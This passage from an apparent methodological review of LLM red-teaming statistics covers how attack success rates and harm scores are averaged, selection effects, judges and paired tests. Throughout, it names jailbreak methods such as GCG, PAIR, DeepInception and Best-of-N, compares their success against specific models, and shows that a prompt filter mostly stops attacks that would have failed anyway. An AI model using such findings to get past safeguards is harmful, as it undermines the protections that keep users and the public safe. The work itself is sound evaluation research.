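| 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 392 | 50 | 49 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The method and the target model are the same in both rows. With one attempt, nearly all the successes are on easy queries. With 392 attempts, about half are on hard queries, so the conditional mean falls while the all-query mean triples. If a study gives its own attack hundreds of attempts and an older attack only one, that difference could make its own attack look much more successful and noticeably milder.

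Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether generation settings matter apart from the number of attempts. They sampled 49 responses per request from Llama 2 under each of 49 settings, including different temperatures, which control how random the output is. With one response per request, the ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. With the best of 49 responses, it rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to a small chance, which can be enough for one of 49 tries to succeed.

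Repeated attempts alone can sometimes succeed on nearly as many requests as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent them unchanged to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, though under a slightly different judge.

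Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many attempts each one got. At first, DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, and an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they gave DeepInception five responses and the rewriting attack a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. Each attack then had at most five responses, but the rewriting attack had also lost four of its five starting points, so the response limit can't explain the whole change. Some of the difference may also be chance, because they didn't repeat the runs.

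### The best response or the average one

If a query drew several responses, the researchers have to turn their scores into one, for example by taking the highest or the mean. If four responses score 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, the highest is 0.8 and the mean is 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the query counts as a success only if the researchers use the highest score. Their choice therefore affects both the query's harm score and whether the query enters the average over successful attacks.

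Either rule can be reasonable, depending on whether the attacker can recognise a good answer and discard the others, which suits the best response, or has to act on whatever comes back, which suits the mean. But taking the best response also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed responses as successes, independently each time, would record a success on 39.5% of queries if each had 50 failed responses.

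*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this in Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes characters in a request and can try up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested. But when the paper multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people had also labelled harmful, Best-of-N came last. This correction is rough because it ignores successes that the judge missed, since nobody labelled the responses it rejected. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each query instead of stopping at the first, because it is less likely that all of them are false alarms.

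A third option is to average over all successful responses without grouping them by query, which gives more weight to easy queries because they yield more successes. If one query yields 40 successful responses that each score 0.8 and another yields one that scores 0.4, the average over responses is 0.79, whereas the average over the two queries is 0.60.

### Queries the model answers anyway

Instead of using the harm difference, some researchers first remove the requests that the target model answers without an attack. On Vicuna, this would remove 12 of the 50 requests in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, leaving 38. Removing them can change an attack's ASR a great deal. For example, one attack, which puts examples of harmful questions and answers before the request, succeeded on 22 of the 50. Its ASR would fall from 44% to 26% if those 22 include all 12 removed requests, and rise to 58%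 if they include none.

This kind of filtering is fair as long as every method is tested on the same shortened list, because what stays on the list doesn't depend on how any method performed. Problems arise when someone compares results from studies that filtered separately.

Which requests the filter removes depends on the judge and the number of attempts. With one attempt at each request, Llama 2 answered none of the 50, so the filter would remove nothing. Nguyen and colleagues also sent it each unchanged request 100 times. Under the Qwen3 judge, it gave at least one successful answer to half of the requests, so the filter would remove 25. Under keyword matching, it did so for every request, so the filter would remove all 50. In an informal reading of the responses, about 42% of requests had at least one success, close to the Qwen3 judge's 50%.

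A high success rate without an attack can also mean that the queries aren't very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the 160 requests from the earlier comparison, where models complied with 31% to 52% of them in their original form. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. Answers to such requests count as successes but do little harm, so they raise the ASR and lower the conditional mean.

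*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes another filter, which keeps only the 41 of 100 kinds of request that judges assess most accurately, with an average accuracy of 70%. This should make the labels more trustworthy, but it may leave out subtler harms such as propaganda, which the study suggests are harder to judge than explicit violence.

### Conditional figures from published results

Nguyen and colleagues report success rates and mean harm scores over all 50 requests, but not mean scores over successful attacks only. Readers can calculate those means if they assume that failed attacks scored 0. The table gives the results for Llama 2 under the Qwen3 judge. It leaves out the other three attacks because they had no successes on that model.

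| Attack | Successes out of 50 | All-query mean harm | Implied conditional mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 15 | 0.280 | 0.93 |
| Persuasive rewording | 11 | 0.220 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 9 | 0.175 | 0.97 |
| PAIR (a second model refines the prompt) | 4 | 0.080 | 1.00 |
| Translation | 1 | 0.015 | 0.75 |

DeepInception is well ahead on both success rate and all-query mean harm, yet it comes fourth of five on the implied conditional mean. PAIR ties for first with four successes. This reversal fits the earlier 100-query example, but small scores on a few failed requests could erase it. If three of PAIR's 46 failed requests had scored 0.125 each, its conditional mean would be 0.91, below DeepInception's. Failures didn't always score 0 in this study, since one attack on Vicuna had a mean harm score slightly above its ASR. The averages also don't show why DeepInception's successes scored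 lower. It may have succeeded on harder requests, or its science-fiction framing may have made all its answers less convincing.

Researchers who test several target models must also choose between pooling all successes and averaging the models' means. Suppose a method has 90 successes on one model, with a mean harm of 0.6, and 10 on another, with a mean of 0.9. Pooling gives 0.63, and averaging the two means gives 0.75. The pooled figure gives most weight to the model that the method breaks most often, so two methods can differ because their successes fall on different models. The choice hardly matters for DeepInception, whose implied figures are 0.93 pooled and 0.92 averaged over the three models. The rewriting attack has no successes on Llama 2, so an average of the models' means would have to leave that model out. All-query means avoid the problem when every model gets the same number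 of requests, because pooling and averaging then give the same result.

Published severity tables don't always make clear which attempts they average over. For example, *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists average toxicity scores for seven of the 26 models it compares, using Perspective API, an automated service for rating text. The methods section defines the score as a measure of "model outputs", which suggests that the average includes all responses, but the discussion of the table refers to toxicity in "unsafe outputs", which suggests that it includes only successful attacks.

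The second reading fits the numbers better. On 37 requests about violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 unsafe responses and had an average toxicity of 0.76. If that average covers all 37 responses, the 26 safe ones must have averaged at least 0.66, even if every unsafe one scored the maximum of 1. That would be surprisingly high for responses that mostly refused or deflected, though the scoring service may have given them higher scores because they mentioned violence.

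The denominator greatly affects what the table means. Gemini gave 6 unsafe responses to 37 requests about sexual crime, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, an openly available reasoning model, gave 26. Their average toxicity scores were 0.52 and 0.50, respectively. If these averages cover only unsafe responses, counting each safe response as 0 gives averages over all 37 requests of 0.08 for Gemini and 0.35 for DAPO-Qwen-32B. This table compares models under the same attacks, but a table comparing attack methods would be just as hard to interpret if it didn't state the denominator.

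## Selection effects measured in language-model evaluations

Measuring how far a conditional average differs from a full one requires scores for the cases the conditional average leaves out. Three studies from 2026 had those scores. One covers reasoning that models wrote for questions they answered correctly, another stereotyped answers among the questions a model chose to answer, and the third attack prompts that got past a filter. None compares the mean harm of two red-teaming methods, but all three give an idea of how large selection effects are with real models.

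### Reasoning on correct answers only

Models often write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. Pan and Pan, who derived the covariance identity used earlier, tested this with arithmetic problems in which later values depend on earlier ones. The model solves a problem and then, in a separate prompt, is given a version with one intermediate value replaced. A program recalculates the later steps, and the model counts as compliant if its answer to the changed version matches the program's.

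The program can do this whether or not the model solved the original problem. Pan and Pan could therefore calculate the compliance rate over all problems as well as over those with a correct original answer. Most questions in ordinary language have no single checkable answer after such a change, so the full figure is usually out of reach there. (Compliance is a loose measure of faithfulness in this design, since each prompt stands alone and the model only has to solve a second problem. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two averages.)

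The main run used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer ZhipuAI, on 1,000 problems.

| Original answer | Compliant | Not compliant | Total | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 299 | 216 | 515 | 58.1% |
| Wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 | 42.9% |
| All | 507 | 493 | 1,000 | 50.7% |

Scoring only the correct answers raises the rate by 7.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). Pan and Pan counted 72 missing or unreadable responses as non-compliant. If those responses are dropped instead, the increase is 7.1 points.

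The gap was also positive for the other three models that made a reasonable number of mistakes, though two of the confidence intervals include zero.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Compliance, all | Compliance, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
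| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

When Pan and Pan pooled results from the four models, the odds of complying were 1.7 times as high on problems with a correct original answer. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.000001) and remains so without GLM-5.3 (p = 0.025).

The ranking also changes. DeepSeek-v4-pro has the highest compliance rate over all problems but the third highest over correct answers only. This reversal could easily be noise, because the top three models are within 0.7 points of each other on correct answers and DeepSeek-v4-pro had only 133 of them.

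Part of the gap arises because correct answers come disproportionately from short problems. GLM-5.3 was right 75% of the time and complied 92% of the time on problems with one operation that the test could change, compared with 36% and 41% on problems with eight. When problems are grouped by the number of these operations, differences between the groups account for 3.1 of the gap's 7.4 points, or 42.8% (interval 26.8% to 69.1%). Pan and Pan do not explain the other 4.2 points, which come from within the groups.

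The 42.8% is a poor estimate of how much difficulty matters, because the number of operations is a rough guide to difficulty. GLM-5.3 complied on 55% of the problems with eleven operations but 38% of those with three. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, the share between groups was 21.9%, with an interval from below zero to above 100%.

Pan and Pan also tried to correct the conditional figure using only the correct answers, giving more weight to those on long problems to restore the original mix. Two ways of calculating the weights lowered GLM-5.3's rate from 58.1% to 56.4% and 55.5%, but the true figure was 50.7%. A red-teaming researcher who adjusts for the category of each request, for example, could likewise be left with most of the bias.

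The measured gaps are much smaller than those in Pan and Pan's hypothetical example with shortcuts, where one model's score fell by almost 40 points. When Pan and Pan applied a simple version of the shortcut model to their four real language models, it predicted gaps of 12 to 56 points, at least six times the observed ones, and required a negative probability for one of the language models.

The 7.4 points can't be carried over directly to harm scores. Compliance and correctness come from separate prompts, so GLM-5.3 could comply after a wrong answer, and did so 43% of the time. In red teaming, the harm score and the success label describe the same response, and failed attacks usually score close to 0. A method's mean over successful attacks is therefore often much more than 7 points above its mean over all queries on a 100-point scale.

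A closer parallel is averaging one method's harm scores over the queries where another method succeeded. In the 100-query example, this raised method B's average from 0.71 to 0.85. Pan and Pan's results make a shift of several points plausible for real systems. But their paper is a preprint, and arithmetic is the only kind of task on which they tested a model that wasn't almost always right. On logic circuits, GLM-5.3 was right 99.5% of the time, too often for a gap to show.

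### Stereotypes among answered questions

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, found that a conditional figure rose while the full figure fell by more than half. Han used the 8,139 ambiguous items in KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark for social bias. Each item asks a question about people that the accompanying text doesn't give enough information to answer. The correct response is "unknown". Of the other two options, one fits a stereotype and the other goes against it.

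Han trained Qwen3.8-27B further in stages, first to write in a shorter, plainer style and later to be safer on social topics, using 2,757 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After the safety stage, the share of all ambiguous items with a stereotyped answer fell from 17.2% to 6.7%, because the model chose "unknown" much more often. Among answers other than "unknown", the stereotyped share rose from 86.2% to 93.0%, which could make the safety training appear to have made the model more prejudiced.

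Han compared the two versions item by item. The rows below give the response before the safety stage, and the columns give the response after it.

| Before / after | Unknown | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Unreadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 6,421 | 11 | 0 | 87 | 6,519 |
| Stereotyped | 827 | 517 | 10 | 43 | 1,397 |
| Counter-stereotyped | 168 | 7 | 30 | 18 | 223 |
| Total | 7,416 | 535 | 40 | 148 | 8,139 |

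Almost none of the rise comes from new stereotyped answers. Of the 535 stereotyped answers after the safety stage, 517 were already stereotyped before it. The model switched to "unknown" on 75% of the items where it had gone against the stereotype (168 of 223), but on only 59% of those where it had followed the stereotype (827 of 1,397). Stereotyped answers therefore make up a larger share of the answers that remain, even though both kinds became rarer.

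The table also gives the comparison on items that both versions answered. There are 564 of these, in the four cells where both responses are either stereotyped or counter-stereotyped. Before the safety stage, 527 of the answers were stereotyped (93.4%), and afterwards 524 were (92.9%). The stereotyped share therefore fell by 0.5 points on the same items, and the composition effect accounts for the whole rise of 6.8 points and slightly more:

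93.0 − 86.2 = −0.5 + 7.3

Han also ran a permutation test, which randomly swaps the labels of the two versions many times and records the gap each time. In a fair comparison, these gaps should scatter around zero. Instead they lay between +4.73 and +7.04 points, and the observed rise was inside that range (p = 0.87). A rise of that size would therefore be expected even if the safety stage had no effect on which answer the model preferred.

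The item-by-item table helps explain why shuffling doesn't bring the gap to zero. The two versions gave different answers on only 17 of the 564 items that both answered. Swapping any combination of those 17 answers between the versions still leaves a gap of at least about 5 points, because the 1,056 items that only the earlier version answered stay in its average.

The test assumes that items are independent, but many KoBBQ items come from the same templates, so Han uses the test only as a diagnostic, and the argument doesn't depend on it. Han had earlier claimed that the safety stage raised the stereotyped share, but withdrew the claim after these checks.

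The same problem affects a wider comparison between the original model and five of the versions that Han trained. Three of the five were also trained to include risk warnings in investment advice.

| Training, in order | Items answered | Stereotyped, of answered | Stereotyped, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.6% | 86.2% | 16.0% |
| Style | 19.9% | 86.2% | 17.2% |
| Style, warnings | 12.2% | 88.0% | 10.7% |
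| Style, safety, warnings | 8.2% | 92.1% | 7.6% |
| Style, safety | 7.2% | 93.0% | 6.7% |
| Style, warnings, safety | 3.0% | 90.2% | 2.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, just as mean harm over all queries is the product of ASR and conditional mean harm when failures score 0. Of the six versions, the one with style and safety training has the highest stereotyped share among answered items but the second-lowest over all items. The original model has the lowest share among answered items but the second-highest over all items.

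Han's study is the closest of the three to the problem with harm scores, because an "unknown" naturally counts as zero, as a refusal usually does. But Han compared versions of a model on the same questions, which is more like comparing two defences than two attacks, and the answers have no degrees of severity. The evidence comes from a preprint about one model and one Korean benchmark. Han also tried the English benchmark on which KoBBQ is based, but the original model chose "unknown" on 95.6% of its ambiguous items. That left at most 68 answers per version, too few to detect a difference of less than about 25 points.

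### Attacks that get past a filter

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a filter that blocks prompts before the target model responds. The filter scores each prompt using the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a prompt influences the processing of another part. They trained the score to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and investigated whether it also identifies the attacks that work.

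They took 100 harmful requests, put each into one of five types of jailbreak template and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, counted 27 successes, compared with 5 for the same requests without a template. The filter's threshold was meant to block 5% of harmless prompts and in a check blocked 5.7%. Applied to the 100 attacks, it gave these results:

| | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | Total | Success rate |
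|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27 | 73 | 100 | 0.270 |
| Blocked | 4 | 31 | 35 | 0.114 |
| Admitted | 23 | 42 | 65 | 0.354 |

The filter stops 4 attacks that would have worked, yet the success rate among admitted prompts rises from 27% (27/100) to 35% (23/65) because the numerator falls by 15% and the denominator by 35%. Dividing by the original 100 attacks gives a success rate of 23%, down from 27%, which correctly shows an improvement.

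A stricter threshold, which blocks 11.1% of harmless prompts, makes the contrast larger. It blocks 8 of the successful attacks and 59 of the failed ones, leaving 19 successes among 33 admitted prompts. The success rate among admitted prompts is 0.58, more than double the original rate, even though the number of successful attacks fell by almost a third.

The success rate among admitted prompts rises because the score tends to be lower for attacks that work. A randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time. Luo and colleagues also trained a score on attack success instead. When it blocked the same share of prompts, the success rate among those admitted fell to 0.062.

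The conditional rate measures how likely an attack is to work once it has passed the filter. It also shows that the filter mostly stops attacks that would have failed anyway. Blocking 35 of the 100 prompts at random would have stopped about 9 successful attacks, while the filter stopped 4. But random blocking would also turn away 35% of harmless users. Compared with random blocking that turns away the same share of harmless prompts as the filter, the filter stops about 2.6 times as many successful attacks.

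Luo and colleagues warn that the filter shrinks the denominator of this rate, so a rise in the rate doesn't mean the filter is worse than no filter. The size of the rise depends on which prompts are in the pool. When they added an equal number of harmless requests in the same templates, the rise relative to random blocking shrank from 8.4 points to 0.7.

These figures are success rates, so they don't measure how harmful the successful answers were. They are also based on only 27 successes, as counted by one judge. A second judge accepted only 14 of the 27, although the score ranked successes below failures to the same extent under both judges. For red teaming, the result applies most directly to studies of defences, because any defence that stops weak attacks more often than strong ones can raise an average taken over the attacks that still succeed.

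### How large the effect is for harm scores

In these studies' main comparisons, the effect was between 1.6 and 8.4 points, and the stricter filter produced a much larger one. A composition effect of 1.6 to 8.4 points could change the order of two methods whose conditional means are close, but would not explain a 30-point gap. Harm scores could behave differently, though. A brief search of preprints found no direct test on red-teaming data, but may have missed one. Such a test would compare mean harm over successes with mean harm over all queries for two methods.

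Wan and colleagues studied how judges affect ASR, as did Chouldechova and colleagues, but neither group varied the denominator of a harm average. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning attacks, reports that two measures of severity remain linked when responses with a harm score of 0 are excluded, but this does not show how two methods' means compare. The conditional means calculated earlier from Nguyen and colleagues' results do compare methods, and they change the ranking, but they rest on the assumption that every failed attack scored 0.

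The best available evidence on harm scores is from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who compared a jailbreak template with no attack. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the template lowered the average score over non-refused tasks by 9 points but raised the average over all tasks by 55. If refused tasks count as 0, the same pattern holds for two other models. GPT-4o's average over non-refused tasks fell from about 95% to 84%, while its average over all tasks rose from 48.4% to 72.7%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average over non-refused tasks fell from about 73% to 58%, while the average over all tasks rose from 15.7% to 56.1%.

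These falls of 9 to 15 points may be composition effects, with the template leading the models to attempt tasks on which they do less well. The template may also have made the models worse at every task. Scores on the harmless versions of the tasks may help distinguish the two, because models almost never refuse those versions, so the average covers nearly the whole list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 82% on the harmless versions, almost exactly its score under the jailbreak, and 91% on the few harmful tasks it accepted without the jailbreak. This suggests that it had accepted tasks on which it does unusually well, and that most of its 9-point fall is a composition effect. GPT-4o averaged 90% on the harmless versions, about halfway between its scores with and without the jailbreak, so composition may explain only about half of its fall.

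Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a second attack, the forced tool call, on the same tasks. A researcher who had each task's score under both attacks could do the missing test without running new queries.

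## Averages that keep the failed attacks

The simplest way to avoid the selection effect is to keep every query in the average. To compare two methods, researchers run both on the same queries, score every response, including refusals, and subtract one method's score from the other's on each query. The mean of these differences is the all-query paired difference.

In the 100-query example, method B is ahead of method A by 0.05 on each of the 60 easy queries and by 0.50 on each of the 40 hard ones:

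(60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.50) / 100 = +0.23

A led by 0.09 on the conditional means. The 0.23 is also the difference between the two all-query means, 0.71 and 0.48, so readers can calculate it from published averages. Researchers who have the score for each query can put a narrower confidence interval around it.

The size of B's lead depends on the mix of queries, because every query gets the same weight. If 90 of the 100 queries were easy, the lead would be about 0.10. B would lead under any mix, because it is ahead on both kinds of query.

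Studies that report harm differences, which subtract the score of the model's response without an attack, get the same answer. Call that baseline score Y_0. It cancels when both methods face the same query:

(Y_B − Y_0) − (Y_A − Y_0) = Y_B − Y_A

The baseline, which is the harm score of the response to the plain request, doesn't cancel when researchers compare two methods by their averages over successful attacks only, because the methods' successes can have different baselines. It also doesn't cancel if researchers record a harm difference of 0 for every failed attack. If the response to a plain request scores 0.3 and the model's refusal of the same request under attack scores 0, the harm difference should be −0.3, not 0.

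### What a zero means

A refusal is text, so a judge can score how much it would help an attacker. Usually it wouldn't help at all, so a score of 0 is a measurement rather than a guess at a missing value. The score records what the attacker got from that attempt, not how harmful the answer would have been if the attack had worked. Some qualities, such as correctness, may not apply to a refusal.

Many studies automatically assign a score of 0 once the judge labels an attack a failure. This assumes that failed responses contain nothing useful and that the judge would have scored them 0, but neither assumption is quite true. StrongREJECT, the automated judge that Souly and colleagues developed, gave an average score of 0.039 to responses that people had rated completely harmless.

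If A's 40 failures scored c instead of 0, A's all-query mean would rise by 0.4 × c, and B's lead would shrink to 0.23 − 0.4 × c. With c at 0.039, the lead is 0.21. Even if every failure scored just under 0.5, the cut-off for success, B would still lead by about 0.03.

Comparisons are less reliable when the methods' averages are close. Suppose one method fails on 90% of queries and another on 10%, and failed attacks score 0.039 on average. Scoring the failures instead of setting them to 0 then raises the weaker method's average by about 0.03 more than the stronger method's, which could reverse their ranking if their averages differ by only 0.02.

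Scores can also be missing because the judge model refused to give one. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreak benchmark, avoided judge models with strict safety filters because they often refused to score harmful text. The missing scores probably belong to some of the most harmful responses. Recording them as 0 would count severe harm as no harm, and dropping them would bring back the selection effect, so a second judge or a person has to score those responses.

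### Scores that build in the zero

StrongREJECT sets refusals to zero in its formula. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response with ratings of 4 for specific and 3 for convincing scores (0.75 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.625. If the judge labels it a refusal, it scores 0 whatever the ratings. A willing answer with no specific or convincing content also scores 0. That makes sense from the attacker's side, since neither response helps, but the score alone doesn't tell a developer whether the model refused or tried and produced nonsense.

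Souly and colleagues averaged this score over all 313 of their requests for each of 37 jailbreaks, so their rankings don't have the denominator problem. No jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on any of the three models. Picking the best of the 37 for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. Part of that rise comes from taking the highest of many noisy scores, but it also suggests that different jailbreaks do well on different requests, which is when composition effects arise.

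*Speak Easy* (2025), a paper on jailbreaking through simple conversations, uses a similar score based on a geometric mean. The score is the square root of the product of two ratings, one for how actionable a response is and one for how informative it is, and it is set to 0 if the response contains a phrase from a list of refusals. A response rated 1 on one quality and 0 on the other would get 0.5 from an ordinary average but 0 from a geometric mean.

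The refusal factor works less well for agents, which may refuse after carrying out part of a harmful task. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' results, the factor would have removed more than half of Claude 3 Opus's score under the forced tool call.

GuidedBench scores each response by the share of checklist items it includes, with no separate factor for refusal. Each of the 200 questions has its own checklist of things a useful answer would contain, with 4.3 items on average. A refusal normally scores 0 because it includes none of them. Huang and colleagues average the scores over all the questions and call the result the attack success rate, although it is an all-query mean of a graded score. Multiplying it by a severity figure would count severity twice. They weight every item equally because they found ranking the items by risk too subjective, so a response that includes half the items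 scores 0.5 even though it may do more or less than half the harm.

A refusal isn't the lowest-harm outcome in every composite. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, have three judge models label each response as a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal with some lawful general guidance) or a harmful disclosure. When the judges agree, the default settings give these values:

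| Response | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Safe alternative | +0.50 |
| Refusal | 0 |
| Harmful disclosure, low severity | −0.17 |
| Harmful disclosure, medium severity | −0.33 |
| Harmful disclosure, high severity | −0.50 |

A disclaimer reduces the penalty for a disclosure by up to a fifth, and disagreement among the judges subtracts up to 0.1. The final score is the average over all prompts, and higher is safer. It includes the failed attacks but measures more than harm. An attack that turned 40 refusals in 100 into safe alternatives would raise the target model's score by 0.20 without preventing any harmful disclosure. The score is therefore more suitable for a bank choosing a model than for a researcher comparing attacks.

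Risk models use a third kind of composite. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from one type of misuse as

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

When failures score 0, all-query mean harm is the product of the last two terms, which is the expected harm per attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, A would cause 480 units of harm and B 710, where one unit is the harm of a response that scores 1. This calculation assumes that real attackers make the same mix of requests as in the test list and that scores are proportional to actual damage.

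Anterola and colleagues use the formula to separate three ways that AI could increase harm: more attempts, more successes, or worse results from each success. Their main calculations for cyberattacks change the first two and hold harm per success fixed. Composition effects make that assumption risky. The improved version of A succeeds on every query, so holding harm per success at 0.80 would have predicted an average harm of 0.80 per attempt, but the actual average was 0.68. If the new successes had been more harmful than the old ones, the prediction would have been too low. Anterola and colleagues also give a more general version of the formula in which all three terms can change.

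### How certain the difference is

The 0.23 comes from 100 queries, and another 100 might give a different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set and calculating the standard error from the per-question differences:

standard error = (standard deviation of the differences) / √n

In the example, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.222, so the standard error is 0.022. The 95% confidence interval is 0.23 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.19 to 0.27. Without pairing, the standard error would be 0.043 and the interval 0.15 to 0.31. Pairing helps because both methods do worse on the hard queries, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared variation.

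*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise from the choice of questions from noise caused by the model giving different answers to the same question. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the second kind. Wang usually found the second kind to be larger in paired comparisons, so repeated runs can help a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically need to differ by 11 points for statistical significance in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for tests of ability. Repeated runs would help less in red teaming if the target model almost always refused a given prompt or almost always answered it.

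However, repeated runs of one query should not be counted as separate queries. Suppose researchers run each method five times on each of 100 queries, and each query's scores don't change between runs. Treating the 500 differences as independent would shrink the standard error from 0.022 to 0.010, even though the extra runs added no information about other queries. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each query first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages.

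The bootstrap is another option, and *C2-Faith* (2026) explains it for newcomers. To compare two methods on 100 queries, a program draws 100 queries at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the mean difference. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. For each query it draws, the program should include all the runs of both methods. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can resample whole groups this way. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean, but it is useful for more complicated quantities, such as a gap between conditional means.

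Some queries are also related. The 264 tasks in the public test set of Andriushchenko and colleagues cover 66 harmful behaviours, each in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint. Someone comparing attacks on that set should resample the behaviours rather than individual tasks, since a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. Allowing for such grouping can make the standard error much larger. Miller found that it tripled on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

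Many red-teaming studies are small enough for this to matter. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) list evaluations with as few as 40 prompts. They calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts are compatible with a true success rate of 42% to 58%. Even with 313 requests, Souly and colleagues put the worst-case margin of error for one jailbreak's average at ±0.046, at 90% confidence.

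Success labels are yes or no, so they need a different test. McNemar's test starts by counting the queries on which both methods succeed, both fail, or only one succeeds.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 60 | 0 |
| A fails | 40 | 0 |

The test uses only the discordant queries, those on which the methods disagree. Here all 40 favor B. If neither method had an advantage, each discordant query would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of all 40 favoring the same method would be 2 × 0.5⁴⁰, or about 2 in a trillion.

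The advantage of pairing is clearer when success rates are close. Suppose one method succeeds on 60 of 100 queries and another succeeds on the same 60 plus 8 more. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.008, while a standard test that ignores the pairing gives 0.24. If the 8-point gap instead came from 28 queries on which only the second method succeeded and 20 on which only the first did, McNemar's test would give about 0.3.

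Published papers differ in whether they use paired tests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much credit guardrails deserve for refusals, applied McNemar's test to pairs of attacks on the same 100 prompts. In one comparison, the success rate fell from 68% to 5%, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. In another, both attacks failed on every prompt, so there were no discordant pairs to test. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which audits defences against jailbreaks, uses unpaired tests and states that they are unpaired.

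Studies that compare many methods also need to correct for the number of comparisons. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so at least one pair could easily differ significantly at the usual 5% level by chance. The strictest common fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0018.

None of these tests corrects for a biased judge. If a judge scores one method's style of response too high, adding queries will only narrow the interval around a biased estimate. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than 5 million responses and found biases of up to 25% for specific attacks. They suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

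### Harm at every level

A curve can show more than an average. For each harm level t from 0 to 1, it gives the share of all queries on which the response scores at least t. Statisticians call this an exceedance curve. In the example, it takes these values:

| Harm of at least | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 60% |
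| 0.85 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

B's curve is never below A's. The curves are equal between 0.50 and 0.80, where both methods have 60 queries, and B's is higher everywhere else until both reach zero.

Both of the usual summary figures can be read from the curve. Its height at the cut-off for success is the ASR, and the area under it is the all-query mean harm. The area is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 for A and 1.00 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.71 for B. A curve drawn only from successful attacks can mislead in the same way as a conditional mean. At a harm level of 0.60, it would be at 100% for A and 60% for B, although each method reaches that level on 60 queries.

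*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) compares models in a similar way. When one curve is never below another, the first distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over the second. Its average is at least as high under any scoring scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order. This is useful for harm scores because the numbers are partly arbitrary. If a researcher thought a response scored 0.85 was ten times as bad as one scored 0.50 and rescaled the scores to match, B would still have the higher all-query mean.

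Some studies report a few points on such a curve. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares complete and incomplete versions of harmful prompts at several cut-offs for success. Fewer attacks succeed as the cut-off rises, but the gap between the two versions stays at around 10%. This is better evidence of a difference between them than a gap at one cut-off, which might reflect the choice of cut-off.

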